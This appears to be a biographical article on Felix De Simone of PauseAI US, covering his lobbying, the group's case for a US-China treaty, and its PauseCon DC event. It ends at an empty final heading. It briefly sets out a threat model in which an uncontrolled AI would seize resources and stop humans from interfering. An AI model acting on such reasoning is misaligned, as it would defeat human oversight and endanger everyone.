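# Felix De Simone: career and work as organizing director of PauseAI US

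## PauseAI US and De Simone's career before it

Felix De Simone is the organizing director of PauseAI US, an American nonprofit that campaigns for an international treaty to halt the development of the most capable AI systems. Holly Elmore founded the organization and is its executive director (Goldman, 2026, *Pause AI and Stop AI*, *Fortune*). De Simone lobbies members of Congress or their aides directly and also does grassroots lobbying, getting constituents to write to, call or meet their own representatives. Before that he worked on environmental campaigns in at least three states. Almost all public information about those years comes from a few short texts that PauseAI US, Elmore and De Simone wrote between September and November 2024, when the group was introducing its staff to supporters and asking for money.

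### What PauseAI US wants

"Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. PauseAI US wants governments to halt development of these systems by treaty until someone knows how to make them safe. It asks for regulation of the chips that developers need for the most powerful models, a pause on training runs above a set amount of computing power, and enough international cooperation to prevent anyone from building the forbidden systems elsewhere. Training is the computing process that produces a model. The amount of computing used roughly indicates what the model will be able to do, and an inspector could in principle measure it. Systems below the threshold would stay in use.

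PauseAI US wants a treaty, not just an American law, because of competition. Its early documents refer to a proposal in which PauseAI argues that no country or company will hold back for long while its rivals keep training.

All this stems from a fear of superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in almost every field. In *A future worth fighting for*, the text of an April 2026 speech, De Simone argues that humans have come this far because of their intelligence. If they build machines vastly more intelligent than themselves, the machines will be able to outsmart them, and people will no longer be able to correct or stop the machines (usually called loss of control). De Simone thinks this would end humanity, whichever country or company builds superintelligence first.

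In the speech, De Simone doesn't explain why a machine that nobody controls would kill everyone, which is not obvious. People who hold this view usually argue that a system with almost any goal would have reasons to take resources that humans need and to stop humans from interfering, even if it bore them no malice. De Simone relies more on the number and standing of the people who are worried, including Nobel laureates and AI executives who admit to a double-digit chance of disaster. PauseAI US similarly cites surveys of thousands of AI researchers for a 1 in 6 chance of extinction. Those surveys are decent evidence that the worry is common in the field, but much weaker evidence about the size of the risk, because they collect guesses about something that has never happened.

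Not everyone who might support a pause accepts the extinction argument. A commenter on PauseAI US's November 2024 funding appeal (PauseAI US, 2024) said they were highly skeptical of AI extinction but concerned about misinformation, plagiarism and lost jobs, and asked what the movement had to offer such people. PauseAI US replied that it is a coalition of people who want to pause frontier training for whatever reason, including artists, actors worried about digital copies of themselves, and climate activists. On this view, a pause is the sensible thing to do when nobody understands what they are building. That is a reasonable way to run a coalition, but a worldwide halt is a drastic remedy, and it is much easier to justify against extinction than against plagiarism.

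PauseAI US thinks it can be useful even if it doesn't win the treaty. In the same appeal, it expected most of its effect to come from moving the Overton window, the range of policies that the public and politicians treat as acceptable to discuss. If enough people openly ask for a full stop, more moderate safety rules begin to look like the cautious option. The organization also campaigns directly for such rules at the federal and state levels.

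PauseAI US's 2024 appeal listed three staff: Elmore, De Simone and Lee Green, whom the group had just hired to run operations. Salaries came to $260,000 a year, and the main activities were protests and lobbying. More recently, the group has described its program as media work, grassroots lobbying and more than 50 volunteer-led local groups in 25 states.

### PauseAI Global is a different organization

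PauseAI US is easily confused with PauseAI Global. According to PauseAI's *About Us*, Joep Meindertsma started PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023, after putting his job on hold because of the risks he saw in AI. It grew into PauseAI Global, which coordinates national groups in countries from Spain to Nigeria. Its chief executive is Maxime Fournes, a former machine-learning engineer who previously ran the French group, according to PauseAI's *Meet our new CEO, Maxime Fournes*. PauseAI Global also has its own organizing director, Irina Tavera, so De Simone's title is not enough to tell the two organizations apart.

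PauseAI US is not a branch of PauseAI Global, although *About Us* includes Elmore in its list of national chapters. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, da Rui and Fournes point out that the American group has its own leadership and approach. PauseAI Global has publicly disowned the group. Readers discussing the announcement, *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US*, quote its central objection that attacks on people's character conflict with the movement's commitment to nonviolence. They took this to refer to Elmore's public moral judgments of people who work at AI companies. Some thought PauseAI Global was right to cut ties, while others found it absurd to treat criticism of someone's character as a kind of violence.

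The two organizations also approach political work differently. Fournes describes PauseAI Global's real product as a large constituency of people who understand the danger, and is happy to leave most dealings with policymakers to specialist policy groups. PauseAI US lobbies Congress itself, and gave that work to De Simone.

### Student organizing and environmental campaigns

In the 2024 appeal, Elmore described De Simone's record in a single line, saying that he had organized the effective altruism group at the University of Chicago and climate canvassing campaigns. Effective altruism, or EA, is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good, and many of its members work on AI risk. The Chicago group, UChicago EA, runs an introductory course for students, holds weekly meals and reading groups, and helps its members plan careers. In a comment below the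 appeal, Elmore called De Simone a leader of the group but gave no title or dates. UChicago EA's *Effective Altruism at UChicago* describes the membership as undergraduate, graduate and professional students, so he was presumably studying there at the time, but neither he nor Elmore mentions a degree or a year.

PauseAI US's *Gov’t Action Kit* (2024), a plan for mailing material about AI risk to federal officials, includes a short staff biography of De Simone. According to the biography, he started in environmentalism and led grassroots campaigns in Michigan, Massachusetts and California on subjects from ocean conservation to pollinators. He organized groups of more than 40 volunteers, planned events, and met with congressional offices. The biography does not specify what he did in Michigan or for whom.

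In a comment under the funding appeal, De Simone described these campaigns as predominantly grassroots, citing volunteer management, canvassing and coalition-building as examples. Managing volunteers is the least visible of these jobs and probably takes the most time. Someone has to recruit people, teach them what to say, schedule them, and replace the volunteers who quit, which happens often.

Canvassing means going door to door to talk to residents about a bill and collect their support. In 2021 the advocacy group Environment Massachusetts used it to try to get a bill called the 100% Clean Act out of the legislature's energy committee. Environment Massachusetts (2023) thought the best way to convince the committee's chairs and members was to show that their colleagues in the House and Senate wanted the bill. Those colleagues would take an interest if their own voters did. The canvassers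 worked from offices in Amherst and Boston and expected to reach tens of thousands of households, according to WAMC's *Summer Canvassing Campaign Announced To Push Clean Energy Bill In Massachusetts* (2021). Ben Hellerstein, a former state director of the group, described a related project that asked 100 people in each community for a personal statement in favor of renewable energy, which is harder to dismiss than a name on a list.

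Coalition-building applies similar pressure through people who already have some standing. De Simone's biography mentions academics, community groups and local officials. A legislator who hears about the same bill from a scientist and a town official in their district will find it harder to dismiss as one group's concern.

De Simone also lobbied in the Massachusetts and California campaigns, and wrote that he met with about 60 state legislative offices in total. The two legislatures have 320 members, so that is a little under a fifth. He did not say how many of the meetings were with legislators and how many were with aides.

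### The bills in Massachusetts and California

De Simone called these campaigns his "two most noteworthy successes". By his account, he helped persuade both legislatures to pass the bills, one on clean energy and one on pollinator protection, despite opposition from the fossil fuel and pesticide industries. He was replying to a commenter who had asked why anyone should expect him to be good at lobbying. His reply gives some useful detail, but he had reason to present his record favorably, and he did not name the bills, the years or his employer.

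The two California candidates are bills on neonicotinoids, insecticides that can disorient bees at doses too low to kill them, making it harder for them to forage or return to the hive. NRDC's *5 Things to Know About CA Bill to Curb Bee-Killing Neonics* explains that the first, AB 2146 of 2022, would have banned nearly all uses outside farming, including on lawns and golf courses. The legislature passed it, and campaigners urged Governor Gavin Newsom to sign it through appeals such as Environment California's *Tell the governor*, but he vetoed it. A year later he signed a narrower bill, AB 363, sponsored by Environment California and NRDC, a national environmental group. AB 363 ended sales to ordinary gardeners from 2025 but still allowed trained professionals to use the products. It also required the state's pesticide regulator to finish an overdue review of uses outside agriculture, and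 the regulator took first steps toward tighter oversight the following year.

De Simone says the legislature passed the bill, which is true of both the 2022 bill and AB 363. According to his staff biography, he contributed to restrictions on the pesticides, which fits AB 363 better because the 2022 bill never took effect. But someone who worked only on the 2022 bill could fairly say that it contributed to the later restrictions.

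The Massachusetts bill is harder to identify. De Simone most likely means a different clean-energy bill from the 100% Clean Act, the obvious candidate. Environment Massachusetts was still collecting signatures for that act two years after the 2021 canvass, when Maura Healey was governor, so it had not passed in the meantime.

De Simone may have worked for Environment Massachusetts and Environment California, state groups of the national organization Environment America that between them worked on both subjects in both states. This is a guess, because neither he, Elmore, nor either group has said so in any of these accounts, and other organizations backed the same causes.

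The history of California's AB 363 suggests some caution about how much credit De Simone should get for the result. The bill had an author in the Assembly, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, and the backing of several organizations. Environment California's state director, Laura Deehan, described how its staff took the campaign to farmers markets around San Francisco and Los Angeles, and supporters delivered more than 35,000 petition signatures to the governor. The legislature had already approved a broader ban in 2022, so the main uncertainty in 2023 was whether Newsom would sign. Environment California notes that his office got involved early that year. If De Simone met with legislators in 2023, he helped with a vote that the campaign had already won once. If he met with them in 2022, the legislature was still undecided, but the bill he helped to pass was vetoed. Either way, he was one organizer in a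 large campaign, and he claims no more than that when he says he "helped to persuade." His account, if accurate, does show that he had met with dozens of political offices before he lobbied on AI.

### How De Simone came to AI risk

According to the 2024 staff biography, De Simone joined PauseAI after recognizing that AI could end in cataclysm. The published explanation is limited to that one third-person sentence, which mentions no book, conversation or date. The biography also mentions that he was writing a first novel, set in a flourishing future in which people have paused AI development.

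De Simone appears never to have told the story in public. He came closest in the April 2026 speech, when he asked why he was there, but he answered by talking about his love of astronomy and what humanity stands to lose. In his comments under the funding appeal, he goes straight from the state campaigns to Washington, where he had been lobbying since August 2024.

The staff biography describes De Simone's turn from environmentalism to AI safety but doesn't mention the Chicago effective altruism group. The group may have influenced that turn, since effective altruism has brought many people to AI risk, but the group's members also work on global poverty and animal welfare.

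## Joining PauseAI US and lobbying Congress

De Simone had joined PauseAI US by August 2024, but neither he nor the organization seems to have published a hiring date. A March 2024 draft of PauseAI US's *Gov't Action Kit* lists four project leaders, and De Simone is not among them. The September 3 version adds him as organizing director, apparently the earliest dated use of his title. This suggests he joined in the spring or summer, but the March list is weak evidence because it covers only the leaders of one mailing project, and he could have been working on something else.

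He also held posts in the international PauseAI movement, which consisted almost entirely of volunteers. An undated PauseAI list of teams, online by October 2024, named him as leader of the lobbying, communications, local organizers' and oversight teams, the last of which managed all the other teams. Another undated version listed him as leader of all of these except communications. In that version, the lobby team's tasks were to email and meet politicians, maintain the contact database, and teach members how to lobby.

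The lists are undated, so it is unclear whether De Simone volunteered in these teams before Elmore hired him or took them on afterward. He was on the payroll by late 2024. Answering a donor on PauseAI US's page at Manifund, a site for funding charitable projects, Elmore counted him among her full-time employees and called him the group's "dedicated lobbyist". She added that the international body had no full-time staff and lobbied only occasionally.

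### The first months in Washington

De Simone had little earlier lobbying success to build on. In the September 2024 kit, PauseAI US admitted that PauseAI had achieved little through grassroots lobbying. Its volunteers and leaders had met dozens of politicians in the United States and abroad, but no government had passed a law or issued an order in line with its proposal. PauseAI US attributed this to the message, which it called "a tough, tough sell".

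By mid-November De Simone had spoken to 16 congressional offices. He approached both parties, focusing on members with some say over AI through the House science committee, the Senate commerce committee or the House's bipartisan AI task force. He planned to reach more than 50 further offices over the next six months, increasing his pace from about five a month to more than eight. He also wanted to brief dozens of congressional staff at a time on the risk of extinction, pausing as a remedy, and international coordination. When he wrote these plans, PauseAI US had money only until the end of December. Its appeal then raised $100,000, enough for a little over a third of 2025.

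It's unclear how much of the plan he carried out. PauseAI US now reports 194 meetings with lawmakers and more than 5,000 calls and emails. Those meetings could easily include the 50 offices, but the meeting count covers the whole organization, isn't broken down by year or attendee, and presumably includes the volunteers' meetings of April 2026. Neither De Simone nor PauseAI US appears to have reported holding the briefings.

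De Simone wrote that many offices had never heard of loss of control until he brought it up, and that they were more receptive than one might expect, occasionally even to a pause. *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, by Orpheus and hath, discusses 50 to 70 earlier meetings that Orpheus, a pseudonymous advocate, held with congressional aides in May and June 2023. Congress has 535 voting members, so many offices could have missed that effort, which makes De Simone's impression believable. But some of the people he most wanted to reach had heard the warnings and become less receptive to them. Representative Ted Lieu said in 2023 that he was "freaked out" by frontier AI. A year later, as co-chair of the House task force, he was unconvinced that Congress needed to crack down, according to *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand*, which describes a lobbying campaign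 led by IBM and Meta.

De Simone adapted his vocabulary to this audience. He presented a pause as "pro-safe innovation", compared AI with aviation and nuclear power, which governments already regulate, and described concrete disasters with as little jargon as he could. This was a sensible way to persuade them, but the aviation comparison supports ordinary safety rules better than a halt, because regulators certify aircraft one design at a time while the industry keeps building new ones.

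As part of his grassroots lobbying, he ran regular workshops on PauseAI US's Discord server where members of the public wrote letters and emails to officials. PauseAI US timed the workshops to particular events. One set was for SB 1047, a California bill that would have made developers of the largest AI models guard against catastrophic harm. Participants emailed and called members of both houses of the state legislature, which passed the bill in August 2024. Newsom vetoed it, as he had the broader pesticide bill two years before. In later workshops, participants wrote to attendees of the US AI Safety Conference to say they hoped for a global treaty.

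*Nationwide Action Workshop*, an undated invitation from PauseAI US, describes an introduction to the dangers of AI and the policy options, followed by advice on how to press a member of Congress. PauseAI US told participants that even a handful of letters can influence an office. That is plausible when an office gets almost no mail about a subject, but it would be less plausible if the AI industry's supporters started writing too.

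De Simone also attended activist days around the UN Summit of the Future in New York in September 2024. PauseAI US belonged to a coalition for a "Baruch Plan for AI", named after a 1946 American proposal to put atomic energy under international control. The Soviet Union rejected that proposal, which makes it an awkward model for a campaign that has to show that rival countries can agree.

### The case for a treaty

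When De Simone talks to congressional staff, he has to deal with the belief that America must build superintelligence before China does. An aide who believes this can accept every warning about AI and still conclude that American companies should go faster.

De Simone said in 2024 that his reply starts with loss of control. A weapon is useful to a country because it does what the country wants, and he argues that superintelligence would not. He calls it a "doomsday device" that could end the world no matter who built it. If he is right, the United States would gain nothing by building it first and a great deal from an agreement that nobody builds it. He then tells staff that rivals have made such agreements about nuclear weapons, and that inspectors could check this one by tracking chips, detecting large training runs, and having chips report how their owners use them.

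The first step is weaker than it sounds. In the April 2026 speech, De Simone compared AI companies to a space agency that puts crews on rockets with a 20% chance of blowing up. He also said that the outcome will be the same whoever builds superintelligence first. The two claims are hard to reconcile. If the chance of disaster is 20%, there is an 80% chance that somebody ends up with a superintelligence that works, and it matters very much who. A congressional staffer who believes the 20% figure and distrusts Beijing could reasonably still want the US to race. De Simone presumably puts the risk higher, since he said that industry executives with double-digit estimates are, if anything, the optimists, but he gave no figure of his own.

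De Simone could give that staffer a better reply by dropping the claim that everyone is certain to lose, and still keep most of his conclusion. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) start from race advocates' own assumptions that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states put their survival first. They argue that, on those assumptions, racing makes war between great powers more likely, since a country that expects to lose everything has reason to attack before its rival finishes. They argue that racing also raises the risk of losing control of the system and undermines liberal democracy. A lead might not provide much safety either. A speaker presenting a treaty proposal in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* estimated that racing ahead of China would gain only a couple of months.

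His historical examples support his case less well. In 2024 he cited nuclear non-proliferation agreements, and in the 2026 speech he used the 1960s ban on aboveground nuclear tests and the 1980s ban on intermediate-range missiles. Each shows that governments that feared and distrusted each other could still reach an agreement, which answers someone who thinks agreement is impossible. But the test ban left both superpowers free to test underground and build more bombs. The missile treaty removed one class of weapon, and the United States left it in 2019 after accusing Russia of cheating. China joined neither treaty and exploded its first bomb the year after the test ban. It later joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, as one of the five states whose nuclear weapons the treaty recognizes. De Simone wants both China and the United States to give up something that many people in each country expect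 to be decisive, which is more than any of these treaties required.

The argument needs the most detail on verification, but De Simone's published accounts only name the methods. The basic idea is sound, because training a frontier model takes thousands of specialized chips, which only a few companies can make, in data centers that use a conspicuous amount of electricity. Inspectors could count the chips as they leave the factory and check what the data centers do with them.

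Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group, have drafted an agreement along these lines. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of training and restrict dangerous research. The agreement centers on verification because the parties don't trust each other. According to MIRI's *Summary*, it would require developers to accept monitoring of training runs that use more than 10²² arithmetic operations and forbid runs that use more than 10²⁴.

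That ceiling is less than a tenth of the usual estimates of GPT-4's training compute, which OpenAI released in 2023. By a rough calculation, a thousand Nvidia H100 chips running at 40% of their top speed would reach it in about a month. That many chips fit in an ordinary building and use about as much power as one or two large supermarkets, so people outside are unlikely to notice them. Monitoring power use therefore does little to enforce a limit this low, and enforcement depends almost entirely on knowing where the chips are, including those that companies bought before tracking began. A higher limit would be easier to enforce, but it would allow more capable systems. The systems possible below any fixed limit also improve as researchers find more efficient methods, which is presumably why Scher and colleagues want to restrict research as well as training. Research is much harder to inspect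 than a data center because much of it consists of people thinking and running small experiments.

De Simone hasn't publicly said how he would handle hidden chips or where he would set the limit. He could fairly answer that a treaty only has to make a serious attempt at superintelligence slow and risky, even if it misses some violations. Whether that is enough depends on how little computing such an attempt would need, which nobody knows.

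### Whether China would agree

De Simone argues that China could agree to a pause because governments have worked with their adversaries when the alternative was armageddon. The catastrophe would kill Chinese leaders as well as American ones, so if they believed the warnings, they would want a treaty for their own sake. The difficulty is convincing them. PauseAI US can lobby Congress but not the Chinese government, and each government has reason to suspect that the other is asking for a pause in order to catch up or stay ahead.

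Signing a treaty would not be enough either. *Local Detours on A Narrow Path* examines how a treaty proposal by ControlAI, another group that campaigns against superintelligence, might work inside China, and concludes that it would probably struggle because it makes unrealistic assumptions about one-party politics. A national regulator can do little to check a secret state project when both answer to the same party. Foreign inspectors would help, if China let them in. Americans would have to let Chinese inspectors into their own data centers too, and De Simone has not explained how he would persuade Congress to accept that.

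US and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss the risks of AI, and that November Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This gives some support to De Simone's belief that the two countries can negotiate. But keeping AI out of that decision is a very small concession for either side compared with giving up superintelligence.

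### What the lobbying added

The commenter who had asked about De Simone's experience in November 2024 also asked why PauseAI US needed a lobbyist when the Center for AI Policy, the Center for AI Safety and Palisade were already talking to policymakers. The commenter wanted to know what De Simone added and whether he coordinated with these groups.

De Simone said that he shared insights with a few people at like-minded groups and got their feedback on his messaging. The first two organizations worked mostly on domestic regulation, he wrote, while PauseAI US argued for a treaty. He thought its main contribution might be to convince members of Congress that international coordination was both possible and necessary. He also worried that if he stayed away, congressional offices would hear only from groups that wanted an arms race with China. This worry was realistic, since that same month the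 U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, recommended a Manhattan Project to build AI with general, human-like abilities.

Elmore gave a different reason, writing that PauseAI US could push harder to shift the Overton window than the insiders could because its authority came from grassroots support rather than prestige or money. When someone else suggested that Donald Trump's return to office would increase the focus on competition with China and make a pause harder to win support for, she took that as a reason to stay in Washington.

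De Simone's answer was a good one in 2024, but it is now dated. By June 2025, *You should update on how DC is talking about AI* argued that policymakers already knew AI was a big deal and that advocates should move on to what America should do about it. One of its examples is Nathaniel Moran, a Republican congressman who warned about AI that automates AI research and about the danger of letting China develop it first. So a congressional office can understand the technology quite well and still draw the conclusion De Simone was trying to prevent.

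PauseAI US is also no longer unusual in asking Congress for a worldwide ban. Since mid-2025, ControlAI has briefed more than 100 members of Congress and staff on the risk of extinction and the need to prohibit superintelligence globally, a pitch very close to De Simone's. Elmore's reason has held up better because it depends on having constituents to send. PauseAI US has since shifted its emphasis toward constituents, and trains volunteers to make the case to their representatives in person.

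## PauseCon DC and the local groups

From April 11 to 14, 2026, PauseAI US brought its volunteers to Washington for PauseCon DC, four days of training, meetings with congressional offices and a protest. It is the best available example of De Simone's work because an attendee other than De Simone or Elmore described it in detail. The attendee works at MIRI, which drafted the model treaty, but came in a personal capacity. They already wanted a halt to the AI race and left impressed, so their praise needs some discounting. But the account specifies who did what and includes things that went less well.

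### Getting sixty people into congressional offices

De Simone announced the event on February 16 in *PauseCon US* (2026), calling it the group's first nationwide conference on grassroots lobbying. He promised that participants would meet with all of their congressional offices, which for most Americans means one in the House and two in the Senate. The preliminary agenda in *PauseCon US* set aside Saturday for travel and a group dinner, Sunday for training, Monday for meetings and the protest, and Tuesday for any remaining meetings.

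De Simone scheduled the meetings himself for at least sixty people, plus others who canceled. By his count the volunteers came from 18 states, which gave them 36 Senate offices to visit, and about 60 House offices if no two volunteers lived in the same district. The number of meetings was probably well below the total of 96, because some volunteers shared a district and some offices had no time. But even half that many would be three times the 16 offices De Simone had reached in his first few months in Washington.

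Each appointment had to suit a congressional aide's calendar and leave the volunteer time to get there. House and Senate offices are on opposite sides of the Capitol, and the MIRI attendee had to rush across after Representative Donald Norcross's staff moved a meeting forward. When De Simone couldn't get an appointment, volunteers dropped in to leave material and ask whom to contact later. A group from New Jersey did this at Senator Cory Booker's office, where nobody was free to meet.

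The attendee considered arranging meetings one of the hardest steps in lobbying, and was glad De Simone had handled it but a little sorry to have had no practice. De Simone was probably right to arrange the meetings centrally, since so many of the volunteers were lobbying for the first time. But volunteers who have learned only to make the argument still need someone else to arrange their next meeting.

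At Sunday's workshop, PauseAI US told volunteers to open with the treaty, say frankly what worried them, stay nonviolent and obey the law. If an aide asked about AI companies, the official answer was that PauseAI US doesn't work with them. Elmore also gave a talk in favor of a more confrontational style, but the workshop taught people to keep conversations polite and professional. De Simone had made binders for the meetings.

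### What the volunteers asked for

The volunteers led with two requests. They asked each office to support an international treaty, centered on the United States and China, to halt frontier AI development. They also asked members of Congress to say publicly that AI could cause human extinction.

As a more moderate option, they could ask for support for the AI Risk Evaluation Act, which Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced in the Senate in September 2025. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to take part in a federal testing program before releasing them. PauseAI US thought the bill good enough to endorse officially and spend some of its small lobbying budget on. Some volunteers called it a messaging bill, meaning one introduced to make a point, while others thought it was solid regulation. The bill is far short of a pause, since a developer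 that complied could keep building larger systems.

PauseAI US had extra requests for members of particular committees. Volunteers asked members of the foreign affairs committees and the House's China committee for a hearing on extinction risk and a possible treaty, and members of the commerce committees for one on extinction risk and domestic regulation. They also asked members of the Senate commerce committee to push for a floor vote on the Evaluation Act, because the bill had been stuck in that committee for months.

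These smaller requests matter because Congress can't negotiate a treaty. The president does that, the Senate must then approve the result by a two-thirds vote, and the House has no vote. A House member who supports a treaty can do little except say so in public, press the administration, or call a hearing. The public statement is probably the most useful request, because it is easier for a member than a vote and anyone can check later whether the member made it. PauseAI US could run a fair if rough test of its lobbying by comparing the offices its volunteers visited with the members who have since spoken out. It doesn't seem to have published such a comparison.

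Connor Leahy, who co-founded the AI company Conjecture and was a guest speaker at the workshop, advised volunteers to say "multilateral agreement" because "treaty" implies Senate ratification. The MIRI attendee later told De Simone that this was advice for a think-tank expert, not a worried constituent, and that "treaty" fits on a sign. That seems right for most volunteers. But approving a treaty takes 67 senators, and volunteers who use the word should be ready for an aide to point that out.

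Congress has since received a proposal closer to PauseAI US's position than the Evaluation Act. Barrett (2026) reported in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* that Senator Bernie Sanders unveiled a bill on September 23, 2026, that would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence. There is no evidence that PauseCon contributed to the bill, and other groups, including ControlAI, had also been asking Congress for a ban. The bill would be a national law, so it doesn't address the aide's worry that China will carry on alone.

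### The meeting at Veronica Escobar's office

On Tuesday De Simone had one appointment left, with Representative Veronica Escobar, a Democrat from El Paso, Texas. He had arranged it for a constituent who then couldn't attend, so he planned to go alone. Over lunch with a group of volunteers, the MIRI attendee offered to come along. De Simone was pleased to have someone who had worked on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, MIRI's 2025 book about why superintelligence would kill everyone.

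They agreed that the attendee would explain the danger and De Simone would cover policy, where he had more practice. The attendee also showed him a graphic of statements about AI risk by politicians from both parties. De Simone hadn't known about it and said he wished he had seen it when he was making the binders. On the last afternoon, they printed a copy to take with them. Its absence from the binders had been a gap, because an undecided office might well care more about what colleagues in both parties have said than about another warning from an activist.

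A vote kept Escobar away for most of the meeting. She came in briefly to say hello, and De Simone and the attendee made their case to her staff. Other volunteers had similar trouble that week because Congress had just come back from a recess. The pair asked for the treaty and the statement on extinction. They didn't press the committee requests with Democratic offices, because Republicans controlled the committees.

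The attendee thought this might have been the best of their meetings and credited the division of labor. That probably did help, since few people can talk equally well about how AI systems might escape control and about which committee should hold a hearing. But the constituent was absent, and constituents are supposed to be what makes grassroots lobbying work. Escobar's staff heard from a professional lobbyist and an employee of a research institute, neither of whom was reported to be a constituent, so in practice the meeting was direct lobbying.

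PauseAI US told volunteers to treat each meeting as the start of a relationship and to follow up. The attendee planned to follow up with their own representatives' offices. Neither the attendee nor De Simone appears to have published anything about what happened next with Escobar's office.

The attendee found the meetings hard to evaluate, because aides are difficult to read and being friendly to visitors is part of their job. Some asked good questions. One asked how soon the attendee expected dangerous AI, and another asked about PauseAI US's dealings with the AI companies. Two other volunteers from New Jersey left their representative's office with a possible lead on at least two more offices. The attendee called this "Marginal progress!", and nothing published since supports a stronger claim.

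### The protest and De Simone's speech

On Monday afternoon the volunteers gathered on the lawn west of the Capitol. Anthony Fleming, who runs the local group PauseAI DC, organized the protest. The announcement, *PauseAI Capitol Day of Action*, promised a lawful and respectful demonstration with a permit from the Capitol Police and called for regulations to ban unsafe superhuman AI.

De Simone, who had advertised the protest as PauseAI US's largest ever, estimated the crowd at close to 100. If most of the sixty or more people with meetings also came to the lawn, the protest drew only a few dozen others. The MIRI attendee saw some passersby stop to talk but thought the protest got little outside attention, perhaps because people in Washington see so many. The attendee thought it mainly benefited the participants, by making them feel part of a movement.

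De Simone's speech suited an audience that already agreed with him. He introduced himself as a "giant space nerd" and talked about Artemis II, the NASA mission that had just carried a crew around the Moon and back. He said NASA inspects every part and plans every maneuver, which shows that innovation and safety can go together. He compared this with AI companies, which he said are launching a rocket that has a 20% chance of exploding with the whole planet on board.

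NASA's safety record is less reassuring than De Simone suggested. The agency lost two space shuttles and fourteen astronauts, and it later estimated that the earliest shuttle flights had carried roughly a one-in-ten risk of killing the crew, far higher than its managers had believed. This arguably strengthens his argument, because if an agency that understood its rockets could misjudge the danger so badly, companies that don't understand how their systems work have even less reason for confidence. Astronauts also volunteer for the risk, whereas De Simone asked what right AI companies have to gamble with other people's lives. That question matters even to someone who thinks the risk is 2%.

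He called the idea that superintelligence is inevitable "a coward's retort", arguing that the AI industry wouldn't spend millions of dollars fighting regulation if nothing could stop the technology. This doesn't quite follow, because a company that is sure somebody will build superintelligence will still spend money to avoid a law that would only slow it down or help a competitor. The lobbying does show that the industry thinks laws can affect who builds these systems and when. That is enough reason to lobby back, but it doesn't show that a permanent ban would hold.

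De Simone then said that each of his Cold War precedents had followed a scare. The test ban came after the Cuban Missile Crisis, and the missile treaty came after Carl Sagan and other scientists warned of nuclear winter. Kennedy and Khrushchev had just come close to nuclear war themselves. De Simone wants governments to act before they have a comparable fright over AI, so the nuclear winter warning is the closer precedent. But the missile treaty came four years after that warning, and by then Mikhail Gorbachev had come to power and wanted arms cuts for his own reasons.

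Three days before the speech, a man had allegedly tried to firebomb the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Goldman reported that the suspect had posted on PauseAI's public Discord server. PauseAI condemned the attack and said he had never been a member. Elmore said the server was separate from the channels PauseAI US uses for organizing. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher critical of these groups, told Goldman that apocalyptic talk can radicalize anxious young people even when nobody calls for violence. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, warned against grouping campaigners for regulation with people who want to destroy technology by force.

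The published text of De Simone's speech doesn't mention the attack. Some of his language was the kind Weiss-Blatt objects to, such as his charge that the companies "hold us hostage". But everything he asked for was lawful. He told the crowd to demand action from their leaders, and told those leaders to negotiate. One attack isn't enough evidence to tell whether speeches like this push a few listeners toward violence or give frightened people something better to do.

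### Recruiting local leaders

Between large events, PauseAI US depends on its local groups, and De Simone recruits people to lead them. In April 2025, a year before PauseCon, he published a call for volunteer leaders who knew something about AI governance and could give 5 to 10 hours a week. They would hold public events, lobby state and federal officials, get to know local media and activist groups, and join national campaigns. He was open to both students with a few months of campus organizing and people with decades of experience. He also offered students a volunteer summer internship with similar duties, a fixed end date and regular training workshops.

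The expected hours later rose in at least some places. PauseAI US's *Local Group Leader* (2025), a September notice for Miami, listed 5 to 15 a week. In *MICHIGAN local group leader*, PauseAI US wanted someone to get hundreds of letters and phone calls to the state legislature in support of H.B. 4668, a bill that would require safety testing of frontier models and protect whistleblowers. This resembles De Simone's work on environmental campaigns, one of which was in Michigan, though the notice doesn't name its author.

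Local organizers shared their methods at PauseCon. One had talked to people waiting in line at a music festival, and several others immediately planned to do the same. Another had contacted a representative's office repeatedly for weeks until it gave its support. A third had run a petition table where people saw "AI" on the banner, asked whether the group was for or against it, and signed as soon as they heard "against". This is an easy way to collect names, but a signature from someone who simply hates AI is weak evidence of support for a treaty with China. A congressional aide who phoned the signers might find that many were mainly concerned about their jobs or electric bills.

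The number of groups has grown quickly. PauseAI US counted 15 in the Michigan notice, which it wrote soon after legislators introduced the bill in mid-2025. The undated listing *Local Group Leader* places the organization in 20 cities. By PauseCon it had about 30 groups and wanted about 75 by the end of 2026. Its most recent published figure is more than 50. It would need up to 25 more to reach the target, which seems unlikely in the last weeks of the year.

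It is also hard to judge what the groups do from their number, because PauseAI US doesn't say how many members or meetings a group needs to qualify. Where the groups are may matter more than how many there are. Volunteers came to PauseCon from Boise and Anchorage as well as from New York and California. Alaska has only one House member, so a single volunteer from Anchorage is a constituent of the state's whole delegation, while another volunteer from San Francisco adds very little to the organization's reach in Congress.

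Volunteer-led groups let a small organization grow cheaply. Fifty leaders who each work 5 to 10 hours a week contribute as much time as 6 to 12 full-time employees, and PauseAI US had three employees in late 2024. But volunteers need support. If De Simone spent half an hour a week with each of 50 leaders, that would take 25 hours, more than half of a normal working week, and leave him less time to visit congressional offices. Gates (2026) argues in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers* that grassroots groups get far too little money compared with the rest of AI safety, and that scarcity can make them too timid to act on their ambitions. Gates used to run such a group and is hardly neutral, but judging by the hours involved, PauseAI US will probably need more paid organizers if it keeps adding groups at this rate.

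### De Simone's post in late 2026

The April 2026 speech seems to be the latest dated text that gives De Simone's title. Neither he nor PauseAI US appears to have announced that he has left or changed jobs, so he is probably still organizing director in December 2026, but no public source from the autumn confirms it. He also appears little in the press. When Goldman wrote about PauseAI US in the week of PauseCon, Elmore spoke for the group.

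## Working with Holly Elmore

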